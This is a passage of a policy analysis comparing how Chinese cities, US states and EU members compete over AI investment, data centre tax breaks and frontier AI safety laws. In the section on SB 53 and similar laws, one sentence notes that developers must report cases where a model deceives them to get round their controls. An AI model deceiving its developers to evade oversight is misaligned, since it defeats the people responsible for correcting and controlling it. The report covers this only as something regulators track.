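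Chinese research on the safety of frontier models has grown quickly. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 papers a month in the six months before its spring 2024 report. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) puts the figure at about 36 in June 2025 and 57 by April 2026. Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write roughly one paper in ten. Of the 28 main research groups, 20 were at universities, so national science funding and academic interest may explain more of the growth than city governments do. In 2024, most of the main groups were in Beijing and Shanghai.

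### Safety money and development money

No Chinese city appears to publish its spending on AI safety alongside its spending on AI development. A fair comparison for Shanghai would need to divide the laboratory's budget between building models and making them safe. It would also need the cost of the officials who review filings and the share of the city's subsidies that pays for testing. The result would also depend on whether companies' spending on compliance counts as safety investment. *The State of AI Safety in China* notes that China's rules impose compliance costs that companies in most other countries do not face. Including these costs may make the total considerable, but much of that money goes on controlling content.

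The available figures suggest a large gap. In 2024, Concordia AI found two national science foundation calls that included safety research and had fixed totals. One offered 3 million yuan for six research topics, including two on safety, and the other offered 20 million yuan for eleven topics, including one on safety. If the topics in each call received equal shares, safety research would get about 2.8 million yuan in total. The Beijing development zone's model vouchers are worth about 35 times as much every year. This ratio is rough because it compares national grants with one local subsidy from a different year. It also leaves out what universities and Shanghai AI Laboratory spend from their own budgets.

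Private money for development is far larger. Beijing's AI companies raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). Some of that will pay for safety work inside the companies, but the city gives no breakdown. Researchers outside companies and established institutes have few sources of funding. The writer Nick Corvino, quoted in EconoTimes, describes independent safety researchers as having "basically no money".

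### Whether cities compete on safety

Shanghai is the best evidence that a city can gain standing from AI safety. It hosts the World AI Conference, which held its first plenary session on AI safety in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Premier Li Qiang opened that year's conference, and Xi Jinping attended in 2026. In July 2026, governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. A mayor who hopes to attract such events has some reason to support a respected safety laboratory.

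This kind of competition rewards conferences and institutes more than careful testing. Superiors can compare coal-mining cities by their death figures, but nobody publishes an equivalent for AI. Concordia AI does monitor the risks of individual models, and its results could in principle be grouped by the developer's home city. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold. China Media Project, which is sceptical of China's record, argues that outsiders should judge Chinese AI safety by observable results like these rather than by the number of rules and discussions.

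On present evidence, safety work is concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai and is probably small compared with development spending. The two cities may be competing for prestige in AI safety, but there is little sign that other cities feel the pressure to catch up that they feel over computing centres and subsidies. Even Beijing gives safety little prominence in its main economic targets. The first eight indicators in its digital economy plan for 2026–2030 cover growth, patents, energy efficiency and the use of online services. Of these, only the indicator for data centres' energy efficiency is binding.

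## How US states bid for data centres

American states compete for data centres mainly by letting companies buy the equipment without paying sales tax. Most states charge a sales tax of a few percent, which companies would normally pay on their servers. Private companies own the data centres, so they have less reason to build ones that nobody uses than a Chinese city does when it pays for a computing centre itself.

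### How the exemption works

Virginia, the largest data centre market in the world, exempts servers, routers, chillers and backup generators from sales tax, but not the building. To qualify, a company must usually invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs. Texas requires $200 million and 20 jobs, according to *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (Walczak, 2026). *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) points out that most states wrote such conditions when data centres were much smaller, so nearly every new one now qualifies. It also found no state that limited how much tax one company could avoid or how much revenue the state could lose in a year.

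The exemption usually covers replacement hardware too, and servers last only two to five years. Suppose a company buys servers for $1 billion where the sales tax is 6%. It saves $60 million on the first purchase. If it replaces the servers every five years at the same price, it saves $240 million over 20 years, and if it replaces them every three years, it saves $420 million. A factory that buys a machine for $1 billion and keeps it for 20 years saves the $60 million only once.

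Some of these commitments last for decades. Amazon signed an agreement with Ohio in 2014 that could run until 2055. Officials first expected it to cost the state $77 million, but an opponent of the subsidies told Bloomberg Tax that the cost could reach 20 times as much (*Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking*).

### A bidding contest between two states

Suppose a company will build one data centre in either state A or state B. Hosting it is worth 10 to a state, and a tax exemption costs the state 4 if the company comes. If only one state offers an exemption, the company chooses that state. If both or neither do, each state has an even chance. The table shows each state's expected payoff, with A's first.

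| | B offers nothing | B offers an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| A offers nothing | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A offers an exemption | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

Making an offer raises A's result from 5 to 6 if B offers nothing, and from 0 to 3 if B also makes an offer. The same is true for B, so both make offers and end up with 3 each, although they would have had 5 each if neither had made one. The company gets the 4 that the states give up, and the country still gets one data centre.

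If state A could add a property tax cut worth 1, it would win for certain and still gain 5. State B could then add a slightly larger cut, and so on until hosting was worth almost nothing to the winner.

A state with advantages over its rivals can still face pressure to cut taxes for data centres. Northern Virginia had a dense fibre network and a large share of the early internet industry, yet by the late 2000s it was losing projects to North Carolina and other states that taxed them less. Virginia then introduced a tax exemption for data centres, and other states copied it.

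### How much more companies build

The game includes only one data centre, but lower costs may also lead companies to build more in total. According to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), data centre operators reported investing $48.6 billion in Virginia and saving $1.94 billion in tax in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. Without the exemption, the same investment would have cost roughly 4% more.

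If companies build 1% more for each 1% fall in cost, exemptions on this scale across the country would increase building by about 4%. The increase would be 2% if companies are half as sensitive to cost and 8% if they are twice as sensitive, though all three sensitivities are assumptions. The true effect is probably towards the low end while chips or grid connections are scarce, because the tax savings, like computing vouchers in China, would mostly push up prices. The tax saving is also a smaller share of a data centre's lifetime cost, which includes electricity and other running costs.

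An extra 4% would matter only slightly to the AI race. If the country's computing capacity doubles every year, it grows by 4% in about three weeks, so the exemptions would let the country reach any given capacity about three weeks sooner. Some of the additional machines would store files or stream video rather than run AI. But the exemptions do cover sites meant for frontier AI. Meta has had a full exemption in New Albany, Ohio, since 2017, and it is building one of its gigawatt-scale clusters there.

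Walczak gives reasons to expect a larger effect. He describes a Tax Foundation model in which a data centre costs $1 billion and earns $33 million a year before sales tax. If the state charged sales tax on its equipment, the data centre would pay $58.3 million in the first year and an average of $9.7 million a year afterwards, or 29% of its profit. A tax that large could well stop a project. However, the model assumes a return of only 3.3% a year on the investment. If the same data centre earned $100 million a year, the later payments would take less than 10% of its profit.

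A tax exemption can affect data centre investment much more in one state than in the country as a whole. The research foundation of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce estimated that ending Ohio's exemption would reduce data centre investment there by about a third. If most of the lost investment went to Indiana or Texas instead, the national total would hardly change.

### What the exemptions cost

State officials greatly underestimated how much revenue they would give up.

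| State | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $80–100 million a year (early estimates) | $1.6 billion (fiscal 2025) |
| Texas | $130 million (forecast for fiscal 2025) | over $1 billion (fiscal 2025) |
| Ohio | $20 million (fiscal 2019) | $142 million (forecast for fiscal 2027) |
| Georgia | $10 million (2020) | $625 million (2026) |
| Illinois | $10 million (2020) | $370 million (2023) |

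Most of these figures come from Bloomberg Tax. Only the rows for Virginia and Texas compare an estimate with what happened later, while the others show how fast the cost grew. Virginia's $1.6 billion is lower than the $1.94 billion that companies reported saving, probably because the smaller figure leaves out local sales tax.

Officials could not easily forecast the cost of uncapped exemptions because it depends on how much companies choose to buy. A state knows in advance what a $50 million grant will cost, but it loses more revenue from an uncapped exemption whenever a company expands or chooses more expensive chips. In less than two years, Texas raised its forecast of the cost for fiscal 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion.

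Poor records made the problem worse in Virginia. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which evaluates programmes for lawmakers, had relied on incomplete reports from companies. After a 2021 law required all participating companies to report each year, JLARC raised its estimate for fiscal 2022 from $81 million to $411 million. JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025) attributes the later jump in recorded spending to better reporting and a growing number of data centres.

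### Whether tax breaks change where companies build

Research on other industries suggests that most incentives go to companies that would have come anyway. *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (Bartik, 2018) reviewed earlier estimates and concluded that typical incentives decide the location of between 2 and 25% of the projects that receive them. *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020) found that places that attracted a subsidised company gained jobs in its industry, but found no strong evidence that such deals increased growth in the wider local economy.

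JLARC reached a very different figure for data centres. In 2019 it estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using Virginia's exemption would not have come to the state without the exemption. The difference greatly affects the cost of attracting a project. Suppose each of 100 projects is worth $1 billion and receives a $40 million tax break.

| Projects that came because of the tax break | Cost per project attracted |
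|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | $44 million |
| 25 of 100 | $160 million |
| 2 of 100 | $2 billion |

Data centres may well respond more to taxes than other businesses do. They spend far more on equipment than on staff, and they need few local suppliers, so several states can offer a suitable site. The developer Crusoe was choosing between five states for a $444 million project with 20 jobs when Ohio exempted the project from half the sales tax for ten years. A local development official called the tax break a "major factor" in Crusoe's choice. But the official was asking a state board to approve the exemption, so had a reason to overstate its importance, and companies also gain by exaggerating how much they need one.

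The evidence from California is weaker. The state taxes data centre equipment in full, and it has 11.7% of the existing data centres in the seven leading states but only 3.7% of the planned ones. Walczak links the smaller share of planned centres to the tax, but acknowledges that California is expensive in other ways too.

Even if JLARC's 90% is right, it is only the share of investment that would not otherwise have come to Virginia. Much of that investment would presumably have gone to another state, so the figure is compatible with a small effect on total investment.

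JLARC's latest audit, presented in November 2026, shows that the exemption loses the state money. Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) reports that companies saved an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 to 2025. The business activity that the exemption attracted brought in $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents for every dollar given up.

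Ten months earlier, the tax department's report had presented the exemption as a clear gain that brought in $1.70 in revenue for each dollar of tax savings. Much of the difference comes from local taxes, which made up about two-thirds of the revenue in that report. Without them, the return falls to 53 cents. Virginia's economic development agency, which recruits companies to the state, also compared each year's tax savings with five years of revenue, and counted revenue from jobs that already existed.

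Counties can therefore gain a lot from an exemption that is expensive for the state. Data centres provide almost 45% of Loudoun County's revenue, in northern Virginia, and occupy about 3% of its land. A state study described in WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway* found that servers and electrical equipment added an average of $1.8 billion to the value of each of four new sites around Atlanta. The study concluded that data centres had brought Georgia a net economic gain despite the tax break.

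JLARC also found wider benefits, with each $1 million in lost sales tax producing 29 jobs and adding $6 million to Virginia's economy (Scott 2026, *JLARC*). But the data centres have few permanent jobs. Companies using the exemption had 9,395 in fiscal 2025, when they saved about $207,000 in tax per job.

### Whether the exemption is a subsidy

Walczak, writing for the National Taxpayers Union, a group that advocates lower taxes, rejects the word "subsidy". He argues that a sales tax should fall on what consumers buy, not on the equipment businesses use to produce it. Otherwise, the government taxes the same product more than once.

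Suppose a company buys servers for $100 and uses them to provide a service that it sells for $200. If the state charges a 6% tax on the final sale only, the customer pays $12 in tax. If the state also taxes the servers and the company passes on that $6, the price rises to $206 and the tax on the sale rises to $12.36. The customer then bears $18.36 in tax, about 9% of the original price, and the $6 charged on the servers does not appear on the bill as tax.

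States already accept this reasoning for factories. Of the 45 states with a sales tax, 41 exempt manufacturing equipment automatically, but only New York and West Virginia do so for all data centres. In Texas, the exemption for manufacturers costs $11.5 billion a year, about ten times as much as the one for data centres. Walczak says the manufacturing exemption faces no opposition.

Critics reply that states often do not tax what data centres produce either, such as cloud services for businesses or free services paid for by advertising. If a state taxes neither the servers nor the service, some of this activity may escape sales tax altogether. Walczak answers that most of these services are used to make products that consumers eventually buy, and estimates that free services account for only about 15% of what data centres produce.

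Walczak's argument is a good reason not to treat every lost dollar as a gift. If taxing servers is bad policy, the 4 that each state risks in the game is revenue it should not have been collecting, and competition has pushed states towards a better tax system. But this defence works much better for a general exemption for business equipment than for one reserved for companies that invest $150 million. Walczak would also prefer to give the exemption to every data centre automatically. Whether it is called a gift or good tax policy, the exemption lowers the cost of building computing capacity.

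### The retreat of 2026

Many states reconsidered their offers in 2026. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that wants states to end these tax breaks, counts 40 states that subsidise data centres. According to CBPP's *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills to repeal or restrict these subsidies, but only eight states passed one. Maine alone repealed all its subsidies, though its governor had vetoed a temporary ban on new data centres in April.

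The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their programmes, and Nebraska's governor barred data centres from the state's main business incentive. The pauses are easier to reverse than laws. In 2025, Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, had vetoed an attempt to end the exemption for future data centres, arguing that Ohio had to compete with other states.

Washington state no longer gives data centres a new tax break each time they replace equipment. Its governor, Bob Ferguson, has since proposed ending the remaining exemption for new data centres (Robinson, 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*). Legislative auditors had found that companies in the state's three urban counties saved $42.4 million and reported 53 new permanent jobs, or $800,000 per job (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026, *2026 tax preference review*).

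Virginia came close to a much larger change. *Virginia's starting to question whether its giant tax breaks for data centers* (Diaz and Levy, 2026) reports that the state Senate voted to end its tax exemption for data centres, with support from 21 Democrats and seven Republicans. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that this would "effectively halt investment", but Richard Stuart, a Republican senator, thought it would not slow construction at all. House Democrats and Governor Abigail Spanberger opposed repeal, partly because the state had promised companies the exemption until 2035.

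The dispute held up the state budget until late June and ended in a compromise. Virginia kept the exemption but now taxes the electricity that data centres use, at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year would owe about $9.6 million. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) limits revenue from the tax to $600 million a year and refunds any excess to the operators in proportion to what they paid.

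The new tax recovers at most just under a third of what companies saved through the exemption in fiscal 2025. It may also do little to discourage expansion. Data centres reach the $600 million limit when their combined use is about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and beyond that point a new hall does not increase the industry's total payment.

### What restrains the bidding

Published costs make it harder for officials to present a tax break as free. Virginia's lawmakers could argue over a billion-dollar exemption because companies had to report what they saved. In Texas, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick asked the state Senate to study the exemption, citing a projected cost of $3.3 billion for 2028–2029, up from $14.6 million for 2014–2015. The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia think tank, reports that Governor Greg Abbott has proposed ending it. At least 14 states still do not disclose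 what their subsidies cost, so voters there cannot see how the cost has changed.

Voters notice their electricity bills more readily than lost tax revenue. Governors in Illinois and North Carolina cited household bills when they questioned the tax breaks. Officials can lose votes over rising bills even though data centres are only one cause. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, cited by the National Taxpayers Union (2026), found that fuel costs contributed most to the national increase between 2024 and 2025.

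Public support has fallen quickly. In 2023, 69% of Virginia voters were comfortable with a new data centre in their community, but by 2026, 35% were. *Data centers used to be a prize. States are having second thoughts* (Plautz and Tomich, 2026) reports that residents of a St. Louis suburb voted out half their city council over a nearby project. In the game, lower public support reduces the value of hosting. If that value falls from 10 to 3 while the exemption still costs 4, a state that wins the project ends up 1 worse off, so neither state makes an offer.

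Rising costs can also keep two states in a contest that neither would start. Suppose that hosting is still worth 10 but the exemption now costs 6. If neither state makes an offer, each can expect 5, and a state that makes one alone gets only 4. But if both already make offers, each can expect 2, and a state that stops alone gets nothing. Both may therefore continue until each has reason to believe that the other will stop too.

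Something like this may have helped Virginia's Senate. The industry had long defended its tax break by threatening to build elsewhere, but Aton (2026), in *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, reports that the threat weakened as other states considered restrictions of their own. In Colorado, critics still warned that a bill requiring data centres to use renewable energy would send them to Wyoming, and a rival bill offered new tax breaks.

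The conditions that states attach to their offers reflect voters' complaints. Harpel (2026), an adviser on business incentives, lists investment, jobs and wages as the usual conditions, and says that states increasingly consider local support, water, electricity and noise. None of these conditions requires the companies that use the data centres to test their AI models.

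## Whether US states compete to weaken or strengthen AI safety law

States can attract data centres with tax breaks because a company pays sales tax on servers only in the state where it installs them. Weak safety rules are less effective at attracting developers because a developer that moves to a lenient state may still have to obey the rules of the states where its customers live.

### Rules that a company can escape by moving

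Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $20 million a year, and moving its headquarters to another state would cost $50 million once. If the rule applies only to companies based in the state, the developer recovers the cost of moving in two and a half years. Other states then gain by having no such rule, and the first state has a reason to repeal its own.

If the rule instead applies to every developer that serves people in the state, the move saves nothing. The developer can avoid the rule only by leaving the state's market, which makes sense if it earns less than $20 million a year in profit there. About a fifth of Americans live in California, New York or Illinois, the three states with safety laws for frontier developers, so avoiding all three laws would mean giving up roughly a fifth of American customers.

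A developer can still move its offices out of state in protest against a market-based rule, and the state then loses jobs and tax revenue. But the developer would have to pay for the move and still follow the rule, so lawmakers have less reason to believe a threat to leave.

The main state bills on frontier AI mostly apply to developers with customers in the state, wherever the developers are based. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which never became law, defined developers by the models they trained and had no location test. It also placed duties on operators of large computing clusters, but these are easier to avoid because operators can choose where to build. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has no location test for developers either. Its whistleblower protections are part of the state's Labor Code, so they probably mainly help people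 who work in California.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by moving its office out of New York if New Yorkers can still use its model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this clause could help the law survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states can burden interstate trade.

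The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) similarly requires large developers to file a statement before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major developer in the world.

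Location still matters for models that a company uses only internally. A developer could keep such a model outside New York's law by training it in Texas and letting only its staff there use it. This gap may become important if companies keep their most capable systems to themselves for long periods.

### The threats against SB 1047

SB 1047 was the most demanding of these bills. Before training a large model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, prepare a way to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. The bill would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

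In a letter to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) said the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. It quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state. OpenAI did not say in the letter that it would leave. It wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models, and suggested that states deal with issues like deepfakes and hiring bias and help build data centres.

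*Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reports that Wiener called this a "tired argument", since the bill would also cover companies based elsewhere that served Californians. That is a good answer to the claim that companies could escape the bill by incorporating in another state, but not to the warning that they might withhold models from California.

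Wiener nevertheless weakened the bill in response to industry criticism. He replaced criminal penalties for lying to the government with civil ones and dropped a proposed regulatory agency, though the final text still created a nine-member board. Anthropic, which had opposed an earlier version, then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Early in his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (California Governor's Office, 2024). His main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how risky their use was. Fear of losing companies may have influenced him, but the message does not show that it was the deciding reason.

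### From SB 53 to SB 315

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 followed their report. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it in September 2025.

SB 53 and the laws that followed it require large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also follow the framework, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. The laws define a frontier model by the number of calculations used to train it.

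| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁶ calculations | Over 10²⁶ calculations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of these models | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
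| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline to report incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of computing for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois column is based on the engrossed bill, which predates the final act, but Latham & Watkins give the same fines and starting dates for the law as signed. All three enacted laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

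California's maximum fine fell sharply from SB 1047 to SB 53. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million if the model cost $100 million to train, and up to $100 million if it cost $1 billion. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

The definition of an incident also became narrower. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) if the theft clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, theft of the weights or loss of control over the model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers must still report some cases where a model deceives them to get round their controls. But regulators may not hear about many near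 misses, which they could learn from before anyone is hurt.

### New York's retreat and Illinois's addition

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that this version would have banned large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some "distilled" models, which are smaller models that developers train to imitate larger ones.

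Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the condition that the legislature amend it to more closely match California's law, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendments became law on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. They removed the ban and dropped distilled models from the act.

Yet the amended act is stricter than California's in several ways. It sets a shorter deadline and higher fines for repeated violations, and it creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that large developers must pay for. It also requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while SB 53 requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. The amendments even widened one definition, from critical harm involving 100 deaths or serious injuries to catastrophic risk involving more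 than 50.

However, New York's RAISE Act leaves out SB 53's whistleblower protections, which forbid developers to punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers.

Illinois started from the same template and went further. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, made Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must also publish the auditor's report, with some redactions. California had earlier proposed yearly audits in SB 1047.

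California's SB 53 is much less strict than SB 1047, and New York weakened its own requirements most of the way to California's level. Illinois and New York then added moderate duties to those in California's law. No state has revived the ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risks, which would be the most direct constraint on a developer rushing to release one.

Industry pressure helps explain the fall, but competition between states for companies is only one form that pressure can take. Companies also lobby, and a governor may prefer laws that match other states' laws because they are simpler to defend. Hochul's condition fits either explanation.

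The later additions look more like competition for credit. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom offered the law as a blueprint for other states. A governor who adds audits to it can claim a national first instead of announcing a copy of California's law. All three governors are Democrats, which fits the earlier finding that party politics, rather than rivalry between officials, limits how far good ideas spread between American states. Their shared party also makes the three laws weak evidence of what the other 47 states will do.

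### Lighter rules elsewhere

Texas chose a lighter approach. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mainly bans developing or using AI with certain harmful intentions, such as encouraging suicide. It also lets companies test products under relaxed rules. An earlier bill would have placed much broader duties on companies that used AI for important decisions.

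In March 2025, Virginia's then-governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill to regulate the use of AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, arguing that it would harm job creation and business investment. This is fairly direct evidence of a governor rejecting AI rules to compete for business, but the bill did not address catastrophic risks from frontier models.

A developer can't avoid California's AI safety law, SB 53, just by moving to another state. A company in Austin that sells a frontier model to Californians has the same duties under the law as one in San Francisco. Texas may still attract companies by seeming friendly to business, but it can't exempt them from the rules that matter most to frontier developers.

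There is no good evidence that any developer has moved because of these laws. The closest sign is from 2024, when The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California’s AI bill threatens US innovation* cited unnamed sources who said OpenAI had paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices. The California bill later failed.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI had also raised the possibility of leaving the EU if its rules became too burdensome. By August 2025, OpenAI (2025) was telling California that it intended to sign the EU's code of practice for AI models.

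These cases suggest that lawmakers should give less weight to companies' threats to leave, but they don't show how companies would respond to a much stricter law. SB 1047 never took effect, and SB 53 requires little that would justify the cost of moving.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, which a threat to relocate can't do. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1.

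In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the department considered too burdensome.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so its effect depends on the courts and on how much states want the federal funding it threatens. That threat can work even against a market-based rule, because the state that passes the rule risks losing funding whether or not companies can avoid the rule by moving.

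The order did not stop the two later laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week afterwards, and Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Capitol News Illinois reports that Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling. The order may still have discouraged other states from starting to legislate, but that would be much harder to detect.

A federal law could set a national minimum while leaving stronger state laws in place, so that a lenient state could no longer undercut the others.

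The state laws already allow for federal rules. California and New York may let developers meet a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's own, provided the federal standard is roughly as strict or stricter. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits. If Congress passed a weak law without overriding the states, developers would still have to meet the state requirements.

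### Conflict or duplication

AI companies argue that separate state laws will create a confusing patchwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also warns that SB 315 adds to an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. A developer that has to study 50 laws may spend money on lawyers instead of on testing models, and a small company will find this harder than a large one.

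So far, though, the frontier laws are similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two. All three apply their main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so they largely spare small companies.

None of the main duties in the three states' laws requires a developer to break another state's law. A developer can write one framework that satisfies all three states, and if it reports every incident within 72 hours, it will also meet California's 15-day deadline. The duplication still adds work and expense, because the developer must send separate reports to each state, file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, and pay fees in both.

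States could reduce the burden of complying with different state rules by recognising one another's rules or those of other governments. One bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have treated some developers as complying with part of it if they agreed to follow the EU's safety requirements or reached an agreement with a federal agency. The case for one national law would become stronger if many states added audit requirements with different standards. But that case supports replacing the state laws with an equally strict federal law, not a ten-year moratorium with nothing in their place.

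California and Illinois bar cities and counties from making their own rules on the catastrophic risks of frontier models, so San Francisco and San Jose, for example, cannot use such rules to compete for developers.

### Whether talk of a race with China weakens the rules

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that governments have accepted a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that they must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. On this view, each month gained is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk. The belief makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers substantially, and being ahead makes a country safer.

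The article disputes all three assumptions. For example, it reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, which suggests that a lead of a few months gained by skipping safety work would soon disappear. A short lead could still matter a great deal if the first developer to build a very powerful system gained a decisive advantage, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

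AI companies have cited competition with China and national security in opposing state AI laws. In its letter on California's SB 1047, OpenAI wrote that a federal framework would help America keep its advantage over China. In March 2025, it told the federal government that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Supporters of the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws made similar arguments that May.

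Such talk has not been decisive, however. Three states passed their first frontier laws while it was at its height, and the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. Federal officials may find race talk more persuasive than governors do because they are responsible for national security, while governors answer to voters who worry about harms closer to home.

The record fits a weaker version of the article's claim, in which talk of a race helps make laws milder but does not prevent them. This version is still hard to prove, because companies would oppose costly rules even if China had no AI industry. The race argument is also weak against the actual laws, because publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents should take a small team, and neither seems likely to delay a frontier model by much.

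### Whether disclosure has raised safety investment

Nobody has measured whether these laws have led developers to spend more on safety. The legislatures of California and New York acknowledged in their laws that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. For those companies, the laws initially made an existing practice compulsory, and much of the new spending may go to lawyers and paperwork.

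A disclosure law may protect safety spending during a race even if it doesn't raise that spending in calmer times. A developer that falls behind a rival may be tempted to skip a test, but it now risks a fine if its framework promised that test. In California and Illinois, whistleblowers can also report the skipped test.

But each developer largely decides what its framework promises. A company that promises ten tests and runs eight breaks the law, but it would comply if it had promised only eight. A company may therefore promise less than it intends to do. It may also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Criticism from customers, staff and the press is then the main restraint.

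Public spending on oversight will rise in New York and Illinois because both states charge large developers the cost of administering the law, though the amounts are not yet clear. Illinois's audits should also create paid work for outside safety experts from 2028. Auditors can see unredacted documents, so they may discover whether companies keep their promises.

The reports that states must publish will be of little use for measuring investment in safety, because they will give anonymised totals of incidents, not companies' safety spending or staff numbers. California's first report is due in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's in January 2029. Researchers could learn more by tracking safety staff and testing time at developers just above and just below the $500 million threshold. There may be too few such developers for a firm answer, since Crowell & Moring count only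 a handful of models above 10²⁶ calculations. However, they cite forecasts of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

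## How EU member states compete for AI investment and over its supervision

EU subsidy rules keep governments from bidding for data centres as freely as American states do. Member states still compete for AI investment, and they can compete on how strictly they enforce the AI Act.

### How state aid control limits the bidding

The treaty ban on state aid, which is government help for particular firms, covers grants, tax breaks, cheap loans and land sold below its market price. A government normally has to notify the Commission and wait for a decision before giving such aid. If it pays without approval, the Commission can order it to recover the money with interest. Ireland had to collect about €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple after the EU's highest court upheld such an order in 2024. Governments need no prior approval for aid of up to €300,000 per company over three years, or for several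 common kinds of aid that meet standard conditions.

Some of the rules directly address competition over where companies invest. Governments may cover a larger share of an investment in poor regions than in rich ones. The Commission will not normally approve regional aid that pulls a project away from an equally poor or poorer region, or that leads a company to close the same activity elsewhere in the EU.

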